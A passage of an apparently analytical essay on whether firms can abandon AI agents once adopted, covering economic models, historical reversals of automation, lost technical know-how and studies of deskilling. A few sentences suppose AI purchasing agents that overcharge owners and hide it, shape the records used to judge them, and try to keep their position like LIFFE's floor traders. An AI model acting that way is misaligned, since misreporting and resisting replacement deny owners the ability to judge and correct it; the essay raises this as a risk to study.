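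Both models imply that a firm will not return to the old method alone while its agents cost it less than they save. They differ on whether a return by many firms together would last. Under Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's assumptions, each firm would immediately want to automate again, so the return would last only under permanent pressure, such as a tax. Under Banerjee and Wang's assumptions, it could last without such pressure. They note, however, that permanent pressure would be needed in their model too if local spending had too little influence on firms' choices, as it would if nearly all the customers lived elsewhere.

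I would not rely much on either model to describe a particular industry, since neither paper estimates the size of these effects from data.

 

### A result called irreversibility

Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026) prove a result called "Irreversibility of Automation" in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*. (This is a different Banerjee.) In their model, an organisation gives each task to whoever can do it at the lowest cost, including an allowance for risk. For AI, the allowance covers unreliable work, breaches of regulations and damage to the organisation's reputation.

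Suppose a person costs 100 for a task, and an AI agent costs 70 plus a risk allowance of 20. The agent gets the task. According to the result, the task will never go back to that person, provided that four conditions hold:

- The cost of the human work stays the same.
- The cost of the AI, including risk, never rises.
- Switching costs almost nothing.
- No rule or other constraint reserves work for people.

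Under these conditions the result is close to obvious, because AI that is cheaper today and never gets more expensive will always be cheaper than people whose cost is fixed. The organisation isn't trapped, since it could switch back at no cost, but it prefers to keep using AI.

A growing agency loss would violate the second condition. If the risk allowance in the example rose from 20 to 35, the agent would cost 105 and the person would get the task back. Banerjee and colleagues say that greater AI risk, new regulation or better-skilled people could reverse the change. They also list switching costs, which is odd because the cost of switching back would normally keep the work with AI. The result is not evidence that owners would be unable to stop using agents that had become worse than people.

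### How London lost the Bund

Firms have often faced rivals with cheaper methods. One of the best-documented cases is the London International Financial Futures and Options Exchange (LIFFE), where traders shouted and signalled to each other across a trading floor. Its largest product was the Bund future, a contract to buy or sell German government bonds at a fixed price on a later date. A German exchange, later called Eurex, offered the same contract on computer screens.

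*Bund for Glory, or It's a Long Way to Tip a Market* (Pirrong 2005) reports that LIFFE had about 65 per cent of the trade at the start of 1997. It lost roughly one percentage point a month that year and eight a month from January to July 1998. Eurex had more than 95 per cent by July and practically all of it by October.

LIFFE's trading floor in London kept working even as it lost market share. The gap between buying and selling prices, a standard measure of trading costs, hardly widened there until LIFFE's share had fallen below 20 per cent. Large orders were at first much cheaper in London. In October 1997, a trade of 100 contracts cost about $4 less per contract there than on Eurex, including exchange fees. By January 1998, heavy users of Eurex paid 50 cents less per contract on Eurex than in London.

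By then, Eurex had attracted enough traders to handle large orders about as well as London, with help from the German banks that had supported it for years. On 1 January, it also capped the total fees that each user paid, so large traders who reached the cap paid no fees on additional trades. LIFFE did not cut its fees until 27 March, from 42 pence a contract to 25. Floor trading also needed more labour and equipment. Pirrong cites a Price Waterhouse estimate that carrying out a trade on a floor cost about three times as much as on a screen. He concludes that a difference of around 3 per cent in total trading costs can be enough to move a whole market of this kind.

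LIFFE shows that a method can work nearly as well as ever and still lose its customers. But LIFFE's floor collapsed as fast as it did largely because futures traders want to be where other traders are, so each one who left made the floor less useful to those who stayed. In an article for corporate treasurers, Hodson (2000) described the conventional wisdom that only one exchange in each time zone can survive in a given contract. The manufacturer's buying office differs in that its buyers don't get worse at their jobs when another firm dismisses its own.

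LIFFE was also slow to change because the people who lived off the old method helped to run the exchange. In July 1997, its board met to decide whether to put most of the exchange's resources into electronic trading. The elected members split ten to ten, according to *The Impact of New Technology on the Markets* (1999) by Daniel Hodson, LIFFE's chief executive from 1993 to 1998. The board narrowly backed electronic trading. But in *Has Mutuality Cost the City Dear?* (2000), Hodson says that some directors voted against it to protect their short-term profits, although they knew it was probably better for the exchange. He adds that it was almost impossible to act against the wishes of the floor traders and any other group at once. Hodson has a reputation to defend, but he accepts part of the blame, and Euromoney's *Sorry Liffe, says DTB* also blamed complacency and ownership by members.

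LIFFE survived by adopting its rival's method, though the Bund contract stayed with Eurex. It went from a profit of £57 million in 1997 to a loss of £64 million in 1998, according to *Liffe story* (2024), published by FIA, a futures industry association. *The bright side of Liffe* (Garfield, 1999) reported that the exchange had set out to cut 60 per cent of its 1,000 staff and more than halve its costs. It won nearly 90 per cent of trading in a new contract on euro interest rates. In 2000, its first fully electronic year, it made a pre-tax profit of £12.2 million, according to results carried by Mondo Visione. Euronext, a European exchange group, bought it for £555 million in 2002.

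Floor trading lasted longer for some products. The Independent reported in April 1998 that LIFFE's share of Bund trading was down to 19 per cent, but that it still dominated more complex contracts on short-term interest rates. A spokesperson credited face-to-face trading for that dominance. LIFFE nevertheless closed its last trading pits in November 2000.

### Newspapers and telephone companies

Newspapers once set type with machines that cast each line in hot metal. The *New York Times* last did so in July 1978. In Britain, the print unions resisted computer typesetting until Rupert Murdoch moved his newspapers to a new plant at Wapping in 1986 and dismissed more than 5,000 striking workers. Competing papers soon cut their own printing costs.

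Readers had no reason to pay more for a newspaper set in hot metal, since the words were the same. A large daily that returned to hot metal would have had higher costs, earlier deadlines for its reporters and nothing extra to sell. But the *Saguache Crescent*, a small weekly in Colorado, kept using its old typesetting machine for decades after the large papers had stopped. It had little competition, and its owner ran the machine himself.

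Telephone companies were slower to change. Some independent American companies had automatic switches in the 1890s, while the much larger Bell System still employed operators to connect calls by hand. Bell began replacing them with machines in 1919 and converted its last manual exchange only in 1978. It could wait this long partly because most of its customers had no other phone company to use. Manual switching still disappeared, so a method can die out without much competition, but a firm's owners may then have far more time to decide whether to give it up.

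### Watchmakers and carmakers that went back

Swiss mechanical watchmaking is the best-known case of an old method that recovered. Japan's Seiko began selling a quartz wristwatch at the end of 1969. Quartz watches soon became cheaper and more accurate than mechanical ones, and employment in Swiss watchmaking fell from about 90,000 in 1970 to just over 30,000 in the mid-1980s.

In the early 1980s, Jean-Claude Biver and Jacques Piguet revived Blancpain, a dormant Swiss brand, and sold only mechanical watches. They advertised that there had never been a quartz Blancpain and never would be. The firm could return to the old method while most of the industry was moving to quartz because its customers were paying for the method itself. Mechanical watches are now a minority of the watches Switzerland exports, but they bring in most of the money.

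Old equipment helped too. In 1975, the owners of another Swiss firm, Zenith, ordered it to stop making mechanical movements. An employee named Charles Vermot hid the tools and plans in an attic, and Zenith used them when it resumed production in the 1980s. Without them, Zenith would have had to make new tools, which would have made its return slower and more expensive.

An older way of working has also survived in finance. *Why Hasn't High-Frequency Trading Swept the Board?* (MacKenzie, Hardie and colleagues, 2020) describes two rival ways of trading shares and government bonds. One combines automated high-speed trading with open, anonymous electronic markets, and the other depends on dealers who serve clients. The move to electronic trading ended trading on the London floor, but it has not removed dealers everywhere.

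Some carmakers have returned to some manual work without selling it as a luxury. Tesla tried to automate much of the final assembly of its Model 3, and production fell far behind schedule. In April 2018, its chief executive, Elon Musk, called the excessive automation a mistake and wrote that "humans are underrated". Tesla removed a complicated conveyor system, added an assembly line in a tent with more manual work, and reached its target of 5,000 cars a week at the end of June. In 2016, Mercedes-Benz had replaced some robots with people at its Sindelfingen plant because the robots could not handle the variety of options customers ordered.

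These reversals support the view that owners stop using automation when it performs worse than people. They are weaker evidence that a firm can go back alone. Most of Tesla's competitors had never automated final assembly to the same degree, so Tesla was returning to the industry's normal method. It could hire people who knew the work and buy tools that other carmakers still used. No rival was making cars more cheaply with the kind of automation Tesla gave up.

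### What decides whether a firm can go back

Most of these outcomes follow from what customers would pay for. Blancpain's customers wanted a mechanical watch, while newspaper readers did not care how the printer had set the type. The manufacturer's customers are more like the newspaper readers. They want cheap, reliable goods and are unlikely to pay extra because a person ordered the supplies. A law firm or a school might find more people willing to pay for human work.

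If customers don't care which method a firm uses, the choice depends on which is cheaper, including the cost of switching. Automation did not save Tesla money, but computer typesetting was much cheaper than the method it replaced.

The manufacturer would also need vendors that still deal with people. Its buyers can now phone a vendor for a quote. If most vendors sold only through software, human buyers would have fewer offers and wait longer for answers. Purchasing would then be more like the futures market, where each firm that left the old method made it worse for the rest. Something similar happens in Critch's story. A manufacturer that wants to remain able to return to human buyers should watch how its vendors sell as well as what its competitors do.

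None of these cases involved a machine with aims of its own. A typesetting machine could break down, but it could not overcharge its owner and hide it. Tesla's managers could see how far production was falling short, whereas an AI purchasing agent may produce the records its owners use to judge it. The owners might then keep using the agent even if the old method was already better.

The strongest resistance to change in these cases came from people. LIFFE's floor traders had seats on the board and livelihoods to protect, and they delayed a decision that most observers thought necessary. An AI agent that wanted to keep its position might try to do the same, with better access to the firm's information than the traders had. Nobody can tell from the history of machines how often it would succeed.

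## Whether an organization can recover technical know-how it has lost

Zenith still had its old tools and plans when it went back to making mechanical watches. An organisation that has gone longer without a skill may have no tools, no plans and nobody who remembers the work. It may be able to relearn the skill at some expense, or the skill may be permanently lost.

### Why documents are not enough

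The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, contrast tacit knowledge with explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and copy. They add that some tacit knowledge may be impossible to write down. Their example, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, is riding a bicycle, which most people can do but few can explain, and which nobody teaches a child with a list of instructions.

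A factory's manuals can fall short in the same way. An experienced worker may be unable to describe a knack, or may leave out a step that seems too obvious to mention. A step may also be missing because nobody knows it matters.

### Fogbank

Fogbank is a secret material in some American nuclear warheads. According to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, outside experts think it is an aerogel, an extremely light solid, that sits between the two stages of a hydrogen bomb. The government made it in the 1980s, then closed the plant and took most of the plant apart. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, decided to make the material again to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles.

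By then NNSA had few records of the process, and almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US government's auditor, GAO. Only a pilot plant for small test batches remained. NNSA recognised the risk and had a sensible plan to practise in the pilot plant first, open a new plant two years early so that workers could relearn the process, and develop a substitute in case they failed.

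It carried out little of this on time. The new plant, the first at the site in 30 years, opened about a year late, which halved the time for learning. Work at the pilot plant lapsed in 2003 because other warheads needed the money. The agency dropped the substitute at the start, partly because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again, having made it before. (Its own review of another warhead programme called the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" often wrong.)

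In March 2007 the final batches proved faulty. An urgent effort to fix them failed, and the first refurbished warhead came a year late, in September 2008. The problems cost $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to revive the substitute, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant on standby and its technicians in practice during the delay.

The War Zone reports that engineers reconstructed the process for making Fogbank, a warhead material, from old records, but their version removed an impurity that the warhead needed. They had to change the process to keep the impurity in. Better records would have helped only if the original makers had known that the impurity mattered.

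NNSA denies that it ever lost the recipe for FOGBANK. In an FAQ reproduced by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (*NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK*, 2009), the agency says that any new production line for such a difficult material runs into trouble, and that retirements made this one harder. In the Center's reading of the audit, poor planning and management were at least as responsible for the problems as the shortage of trained staff. These accounts are compatible, because staff would have found the impurity problem sooner under better managers but would still have had to find it.

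The agency recovered the know-how, and $69 million was only about 2 per cent of its 2009 cost estimate for the whole W76 programme. But the recovery took eight years, and few firms would wait that long.

### Stinger missiles

The Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, entered service in 1981. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States sent Ukraine nearly 2,000 Stingers from its own stocks. In May 2022 the Army ordered 1,700 new ones, which the Pentagon expected in 2026. The manufacturer, Raytheon, needed about 30 months just to start producing missiles, according to Defense One's *Raytheon Calls in Retirees to Help Restart Stinger Missile Production* (2023).

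Raytheon brought back retired employees in their seventies to teach new ones, and took old test equipment out of storage. Its engineers also had to redesign circuit boards because some of the electronics were obsolete. Automating the work would have meant redesigning and recertifying the missile, so workers still fitted the nose cone by hand.

Janes (2022) reported that Raytheon was still making some Stinger missiles for a foreign customer, although the Pentagon had not bought one for about 18 years. The Raytheon president's statement that the Stinger had been out of production for 20 years therefore overstates the gap. The motor factory had also stayed in use. Its owner, L3Harris (2024), says it made about 9,000 flight motors for export missiles and for extending the life of American ones. Raytheon thus still had people who could teach the work, a small number of orders and a rich customer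 that wanted missiles quickly, but expanding production still took years.

### Nuclear reactors

France began building a reactor at Civaux in 1991 and did not begin another until December 2007, at Flamanville. The state-owned utility, EDF, planned to finish in 2012 for €3.3 billion. It connected the reactor to the grid in December 2024, and by then estimated the cost at €13.2 billion in 2015 prices. Jean-Martin Folz, a former head of the carmaker Peugeot, reviewed the project for EDF in 2019. He listed a general loss of skills among the causes of the delay and extra cost, along with an unrealistic budget and a design that was far from finished when work began.

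The American gap was longer. The two newest reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, were the first that any US utility had both started and finished since the 1970s. They opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than $30 billion against an original estimate of about $14 billion. Utilities in South Carolina abandoned a similar pair in 2017 after spending about $9 billion.

Both projects used new designs, so lost skills can't explain all of this. China, which had kept building reactors, took about nine years to bring its first reactor of the Flamanville type into operation, while France took seventeen. The comparison is rough, because the Chinese builders started later and could learn from European mistakes. China's first reactors of the Vogtle type also ran more than four years late. Builders who have stayed in practice seem to do much better but still have trouble with new designs.

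### Could the world forget how to make nuclear weapons?

MacKenzie and Spinardi drew a bolder conclusion from tacit knowledge, arguing in a 1995 article that disuse could partly uninvent nuclear weapons. The article reappears in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). If everyone stopped designing and making the weapons for perhaps two generations, they argued, the skills might die with the people who had them. A state could still build a bomb afterwards, but it would have to reinvent it, because the surviving diagrams and instructions would not be enough to copy it.

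Their first evidence is that the original physicists badly misjudged the job. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who was about to lead the laboratory at Los Alamos, thought three experienced men and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. By 1945 the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had expected to be simple.

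They also point to the countries that tried to copy the American bomb. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description in June 1945, but Soviet scientists still took four years to build a copy, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent the bomb. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the original.

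The Soviet case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the four years reflect not only missing know-how but also the work of producing plutonium in a country wrecked by war. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this and raise three objections to their own argument. People would still know that a bomb is possible, which would save them a lot of doubt and wasted effort. They could learn relevant skills from nuclear power stations and from work with conventional explosives. A state content with a crude weapon might not need most of the lost skills.

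An American experiment in the 1960s also suggests that lost know-how can be reinvented. The weapons laboratory at Livermore asked young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from public information, as Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes. They produced a credible design in about three years. But they did not have to build the weapon, and the Fogbank case suggests that much of the difficulty would have come at that stage. Disuse probably makes reinvention slow and expensive, but not impossible. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats fading skills as only one part of making disarmament permanent, alongside dismantling the materials and institutions that support the weapons.

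The article also describes a loss that is harder to notice. From 1958 the United States stopped nuclear tests for three years, and towards the end some senior designers left. Those who stayed came to trust their computer programs more. One of them recalled that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". After testing resumed, an underground test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected the weapons. A firm whose experienced buyers have left may come to trust its AI agents' reports in the same way, and it has no equivalent of a nuclear test to reveal errors in them.

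### When the suppliers leave too

Pisano and Shih (2009), in *Restoring American Competitiveness*, heard managers defend outsourcing by saying they could always reverse it if it went badly. Optimists make the same argument about AI agents. Pisano and Shih thought this argument ignored the damage outsourcing does to what they called the industrial commons, the skills, suppliers and engineering knowledge that many firms in a region share and none of them owns.

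They describe how a region loses its skilled workers and suppliers. When one large firm cuts its costs by moving work abroad, competition pushes its rivals to follow. Experienced people leave the area or change trades, and students choose other subjects. Eventually there is too little work to keep the specialist suppliers, so they leave as well. For a firm that then wants to bring the work home, the loss of these workers and suppliers is a bigger problem than its own mistake.

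American computer makers lost their know-how in stages. In the late 1980s they began paying contractors in South Korea, Taiwan and China to assemble circuit boards, which seemed safe because the American firms kept the designs. The contractors moved on to assembling whole computers, then to managing the supply chain, then to detailed design. By 2009 Asian firms designed nearly every American brand of notebook except Apple's. The makers of rechargeable batteries had followed the electronics industry to Asia, so General Motors had to buy the battery for its new electric car, the Volt, from South Korea. Amazon designed its Kindle 2 e-reader in California but could not have made it in the United States. The display came from Taiwan, the wireless card from South Korea, and the battery, case and circuit board from China.

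Events have partly borne out the predictions Gary Pisano and Willy Shih made in their 2009 article "Restoring American Competitiveness". They expected A123 Systems, which was trying to revive American battery making, to struggle, and it went bankrupt in 2012. They also thought First Solar would be at a big disadvantage in thin-film solar panels, but it became the largest solar manufacturer in the United States. They doubted that Apple could keep its design skills at home for long without manufacturing there, but it still has them.

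Some of the lost manufacturing has also come back. A Korean company was making the Volt's battery cells in Michigan within about five years. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began producing advanced chips in Arizona in late 2024, after sending experienced technicians from Taiwan to help set up the plant and securing up to $6.6 billion in US government grants. In both cases the know-how returned with a foreign company that had never stopped using it. If AI agents took over purchasing everywhere, no such company would be left to bring the know-how back.

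### What recovery depends on

A shorter break in production can do more damage to know-how than a longer one. NNSA had gone about a decade without making Fogbank when it decided to start again, roughly half as long as the Pentagon had gone without buying Stingers. Yet NNSA had almost nobody left to ask, while a few export orders had kept parts of the Stinger line running. This is a reason for the manufacturer to keep a few of its buyers handling real orders, since retired buyers can teach for only a limited time and old manuals will not replace them.

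A firm that has kept its skills can still be delayed if suppliers won't sell it the parts it needs. The retired engineers remembered how to build a Stinger missile, but they could not buy the obsolete electronics it required. Human buyers would have the same trouble if vendors dealt only with software agents.

A customer that refuses to do without the product can solve most of these problems with money. Governments paid for Fogbank, Stingers and reactors because they thought they had to. A firm will pay only if the return is worth it, and delay reduces that return even if rebuilding is cheap. Suppose human buyers would save the manufacturer 12 million rupees a year compared with its faulty agents, going back to them costs 20 million, and the owners look five years ahead. If the buyers could start at once, the owners would gain 40 million. If rebuilding the office took 30 months, as restarting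 the Stinger line did, they would gain 10 million. If it took four years, they would lose 8 million, so they would do better to keep the agents even though the skill could be recovered.

### How office work differs

A buying office should be much easier to rebuild than a warhead plant. It needs no rare materials or safety licences, and new buyers can start with small orders, where mistakes cost little and they can soon tell if they got a bad price. Some of the job takes longer to learn, because a buyer finds out which vendors will help in a shortage only by going through one.

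AI could also provide some of what NNSA lacked. An agent can log every quote it received and every order it placed, and a trainee could work through thousands of them and ask the agent to explain its choices. There seems to be no documented case yet of a firm relearning a trade this way. But the firm is presumably going back to people because the agents buy badly, and a trainee who learns from them may do the same. Records from when people still placed the orders would be safer to learn from.

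The firm must first notice that it has lost know-how. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, argues that good-looking output from AI persuades managers that they have replaced a skill when they have replaced only its visible results. They stop hiring juniors, and the harm appears years later, when something unusual happens and nobody understands the system well enough to deal with it. The paper is a conceptual argument with no new data, but the risk is plausible. NNSA knew that it had no Fogbank, whereas a firm that uses AI for purchasing keeps receiving its supplies and has little reason to ask whether anyone on the staff could have ordered them. It could find out by switching the agents off for one category of goods for a month each year.

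## How quickly people lose skills when AI does the work

A firm that switches off its AI purchasing agents for a month may find that its experienced buyers are out of practice and that the people it hired after the agents arrived never learned to buy. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* calls the first problem deskilling and the second never-skilling. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) adds mis-skilling, in which people learn a flawed method and believe it is sound. Experienced buyers may need only some practice, while people who never learned need the whole training.

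### Doctors who already had the skill

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, in 28.4 per cent of the 795 colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4 per cent of the 648 after it.

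The doctors' unaided detection rate fell by about a fifth within months. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall. It also points out that the season or a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall, since the study of these doctors had no comparison group.

According to The Hospitalist, the centres chose at random which colonoscopies would use the software, so these doctors kept doing many without it. People with that much experience are unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like while they still regularly work unaided. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports that the researchers suggest doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the doctors lost attention more than knowledge, and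 attention may return quickly.

A Norwegian trial gives some support to this reading. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

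| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI than before it. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when their unaided work got worse, so the decline may disappear once the software is removed. The Norwegian design is more relevant to an owner thinking of giving up AI.

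The trial is too small to be conclusive. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23 per cent, which would be nearly as bad as the Polish result. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

Both studies also covered only months of AI use. Scientific American describes a 2018 study of accountants who had relied on an automated system for more than a decade. By the time they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

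### Airline pilots

Pilots have worked with automation for far longer than doctors. In 2014, the psychologist Stephen Casner and his colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off more and more of the automation. The pilots could still fly by hand and read their instruments fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble recognising failed instruments and keeping track of their position without a map display.

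Manual skill can fade too. In 2016, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann reported on 126 airline pilots who had flown a manual approach in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, tended to fly it less precisely than short-haul pilots. The pilots were not assigned to routes at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

### Programmers who never learned

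The clearest evidence of never-skilling comes from a randomised trial at Anthropic. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

The group with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67 per cent, according to Anthropic. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. However, everyone with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it did not.

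The results varied with how people used the assistant. Four people who had it write all the code finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39 per cent. Four who kept asking it to find or check errors took 31 minutes and scored 24 per cent. Seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent, about the same as people without AI. These groups are tiny. People also chose their own approach, so the better learners may have just asked better questions.

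Larger trials had similar results. In *Helped by GPT-5, Then Left to Their Own Devices*, posted in April 2026, Nachez reports on three randomised trials with 1,222 participants. After the researchers took the assistant away, people who had trained with GPT-5 succeeded 57 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for people who had trained without it. The GPT-5 group also gave up almost twice as often, so some of the difference may be a loss of persistence.

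None of this shows what happens to a junior employee over five years. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why this is hard to find out. Controlled studies can measure learning, but only on a small scale, while records of AI use cover many people but don't show what they learned. The paper does not claim that current evidence proves widespread skill loss.

### Doing the work and checking it

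A firm that keeps its AI agents still needs people who can tell when the agents are wrong. For this reason, Shen and Tamkin designed their quiz to test whether people could understand, read and debug code, but not whether they could write it. The gap between people who had worked with AI and those who had worked without it was largest on debugging. The people without AI had to fix more errors during the tasks, which was probably how they learned. The pilots who struggled to notice failed instruments had a similar weakness.

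People may also be slow to realise that they have become worse at checking. Tsim and colleagues cite research in which people who relied more on AI caught fewer of its errors but remained just as confident. They also cite an experiment in which medical students who saw misleading AI explanations made less accurate diagnoses than students who saw no explanation.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that checking AI's work will become the bottleneck as AI improves. Cheaper computing lowers the cost of having AI do a task, but the cost of checking the result depends on scarce human time and experience. When a task is cheap to automate but too expensive to check, firms have an incentive to use AI's work unchecked. Using another AI as the checker may not help, because it may miss the same errors.

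Suppose an agent does a task for 10 rupees and a person would charge 100. If nobody checks the work, the agent's errors cost the firm 60 on average. An expert can catch them all for 40, so the firm pays for the check and spends 50 in total. If experts become scarce and a check costs 95, the checked work costs 105. The firm now spends least by skipping the check, at 70 including the errors. Its agency loss has risen from 40 for the check to 60 for the errors, although the agent is no worse.

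### A model with two possible endings

In 2026, three groups of researchers published mathematical models of how reliance on AI and human skill affect each other. In the first, Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, follow a person who keeps adjusting how much work to delegate. Let s be the person's unaided skill, d the share of tasks delegated, and a the AI's skill, all between 0 and 1. With Huang and Vishnoi's default settings, the rates of change are

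change in s = s(1 − s) × [(1 − d)(1 − s) − 2ds]

change in d = 3d(1 − d) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²].

In the first equation, people gain skill from the tasks they do themselves and lose it on the tasks they delegate. In the second, they delegate more when the AI does better work than they do, and less when it does worse. The multipliers in front keep skill and delegation between 0 and 1.

This feedback has two stable outcomes. People end up either fully skilled and delegating nothing, or unskilled and delegating everything. If they had to delegate a fixed share of their work, there would be only one outcome. A boundary separates the two outcomes, and a better AI moves it so that more people end up unskilled.

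The table follows a buyer with a skill of 0.6 who delegates 20 per cent of the work, either to a weaker AI with a skill of 0.5 or to a better one with a skill of 0.8. Output is 1 minus the average squared shortfall from perfect skill, and the units of time are arbitrary.

| | Time 0 | Time 5 | Time 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker AI: share delegated | 20% | 3% | under 1% |
| Weaker AI: unaided skill | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
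| Weaker AI: output | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Better AI: share delegated | 20% | 77% | nearly 100% |
| Better AI: unaided skill | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Better AI: output | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The better AI gives higher output for a little over the first two units of time. By time 10, output is high in both cases, so the owners might see nothing wrong. But if they switched the AI off, the buyer who had used the better AI would produce only 0.19, while the other would still produce 0.98.

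Under the same equations, the unskilled buyer's skill would return to 0.6 in about four units of time if that buyer did every task unaided from then on. Skill stays low only as long as people can keep delegating. For the owners, losing skill makes it harder to stop using AI agents, possibly much harder, but not impossible.

### The enrichment paradox

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, make recovery much harder. With the same letters, their equations are

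change in s = α(s + 0.01)(1 − s)(1 − d) − βsd

change in d = d(1 − d) × [γ(a − s) + δd].

Here α is the speed of learning, β the speed of forgetting, γ how strongly people respond to a better AI, and δ how strongly they copy others who delegate. People need some skill to learn more, so someone with almost none learns very slowly. The 0.01 stands for what education can still do for a complete beginner.

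Park and colleagues ran simulations with 100 people and found that skill dropped sharply when the AI's ability was about 0.85 of an expert's. People's skill stayed above 0.80 when the AI's ability was below 0.80, but was 0.59 with an AI at 0.85 and 0.16 with one at 0.90. They call this a paradox because improving the tool makes its users less skilled.

I would not put much weight on the model's estimates of how quickly people forget, which come from four sets of studies. One is based on high-school students who used GPT-4 while learning mathematics and then scored 17 per cent lower on an exam, which is better evidence that they failed to learn than that they forgot. Another treats 38 per cent of pilots failing a test as a 38 per cent loss of skill. Each estimate rests on a single result, so the model was bound to fit it.

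Their claim that recovery would take centuries is also hard to accept. It depends on a learning speed of 0.013, apparently per year, which they estimated from international school tests. At that speed, people with no skill would need about 350 years of unaided work to reach half of full skill. Beginners learn purchasing in a few years, at least while somebody can teach them.

### A loss that remains after AI has gone

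Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, studies the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems. People maintain this capacity, z, by exploring: diagnosing faults, testing alternatives and revising their work. If e is the amount of exploring, Battu's example becomes

change in z = 4e × z²(1 − z) − (1 − e)z.

The first term is the capacity that exploring builds, and the second is the capacity that routine work wears away. Because z is squared, capable organisations, which still have mentors and good routines, rebuild faster than weak ones. Without this advantage, capacity would recover smoothly.

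AI that supplies ready answers reduces exploring. In the example, e is 0.85 without AI and falls by 0.06 for every ten percentage points of AI use. At 50 per cent AI use, an organisation that starts with high capacity settles at 0.71. At 60 per cent, capacity eventually falls to zero. The tipping point is about 58 per cent.

Removing the AI restores an organisation's capacity only if enough of that capacity is left. In the example, an organisation that stops using AI completely can recover if it has kept at least about 5 per cent of its capacity. If it only cuts AI use to 50 per cent, it needs to have kept at least 29 per cent. An organisation that waits too long may therefore have to cut its AI use more deeply or add retraining.

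### How close the measured losses are

The studies can't show how close anyone is to these tipping points, because researchers haven't calibrated any of the models to a real job. Huang and Vishnoi and Battu say their models are not calibrated, and Park and colleagues call their threshold a hypothesis.

Rough comparisons look reassuring. The Polish doctors' detection rate fell by 21 per cent, far less than the 95 per cent in Battu's example. Park and colleagues used the Polish result to estimate that doctors lose 2 per cent of their skill a week. At that speed, twelve weeks with AI would have cut the experienced Norwegians' rate from 28 to about 22 per cent, but they scored 27 after several months with it. By Park and colleagues' measure, an average of benchmark scores, GPT-4 had already reached the threshold in March 2023, yet none of the studies above found a collapse. Skills may need more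 time to decay, though, and a high benchmark score doesn't mean that people delegate most of their work.

Skill losses well short of a tipping point can still matter to owners. In the earlier example, where faithful agents were worth 100 million rupees and human buyers 90 million, the manufacturer's owners would tolerate an agency loss of 15 million. If fading skills made the buyers' work worth 5 per cent less, that figure would rise by 30 per cent, to 19.5 million. The increase is this large because the agents and the buyers were worth nearly the same to begin with.

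### Whether practice prevents the loss

Park and colleagues simulated a rule that people must do some tasks without AI. With an AI at 0.90, one AI-free day a week raised long-run skill from 0.16 to 0.31, and two days raised it to 0.53. They say one day a week is enough to preserve most human capability, but 0.31 is less than a third of full skill.

In Huang and Vishnoi's model, the amount of unaided work people need to keep their skills depends almost entirely on how fast those skills fade. With the default settings, people who do 20 per cent of their tasks unaided end up with a skill level of 0.11, and they would need to do 75 per cent unaided to stay at 0.6. If skills faded a twentieth as fast, doing 20 per cent unaided would keep them at 0.71. A firm therefore can't choose a sensible amount of practice until it has tested how quickly its own staff lose skills.

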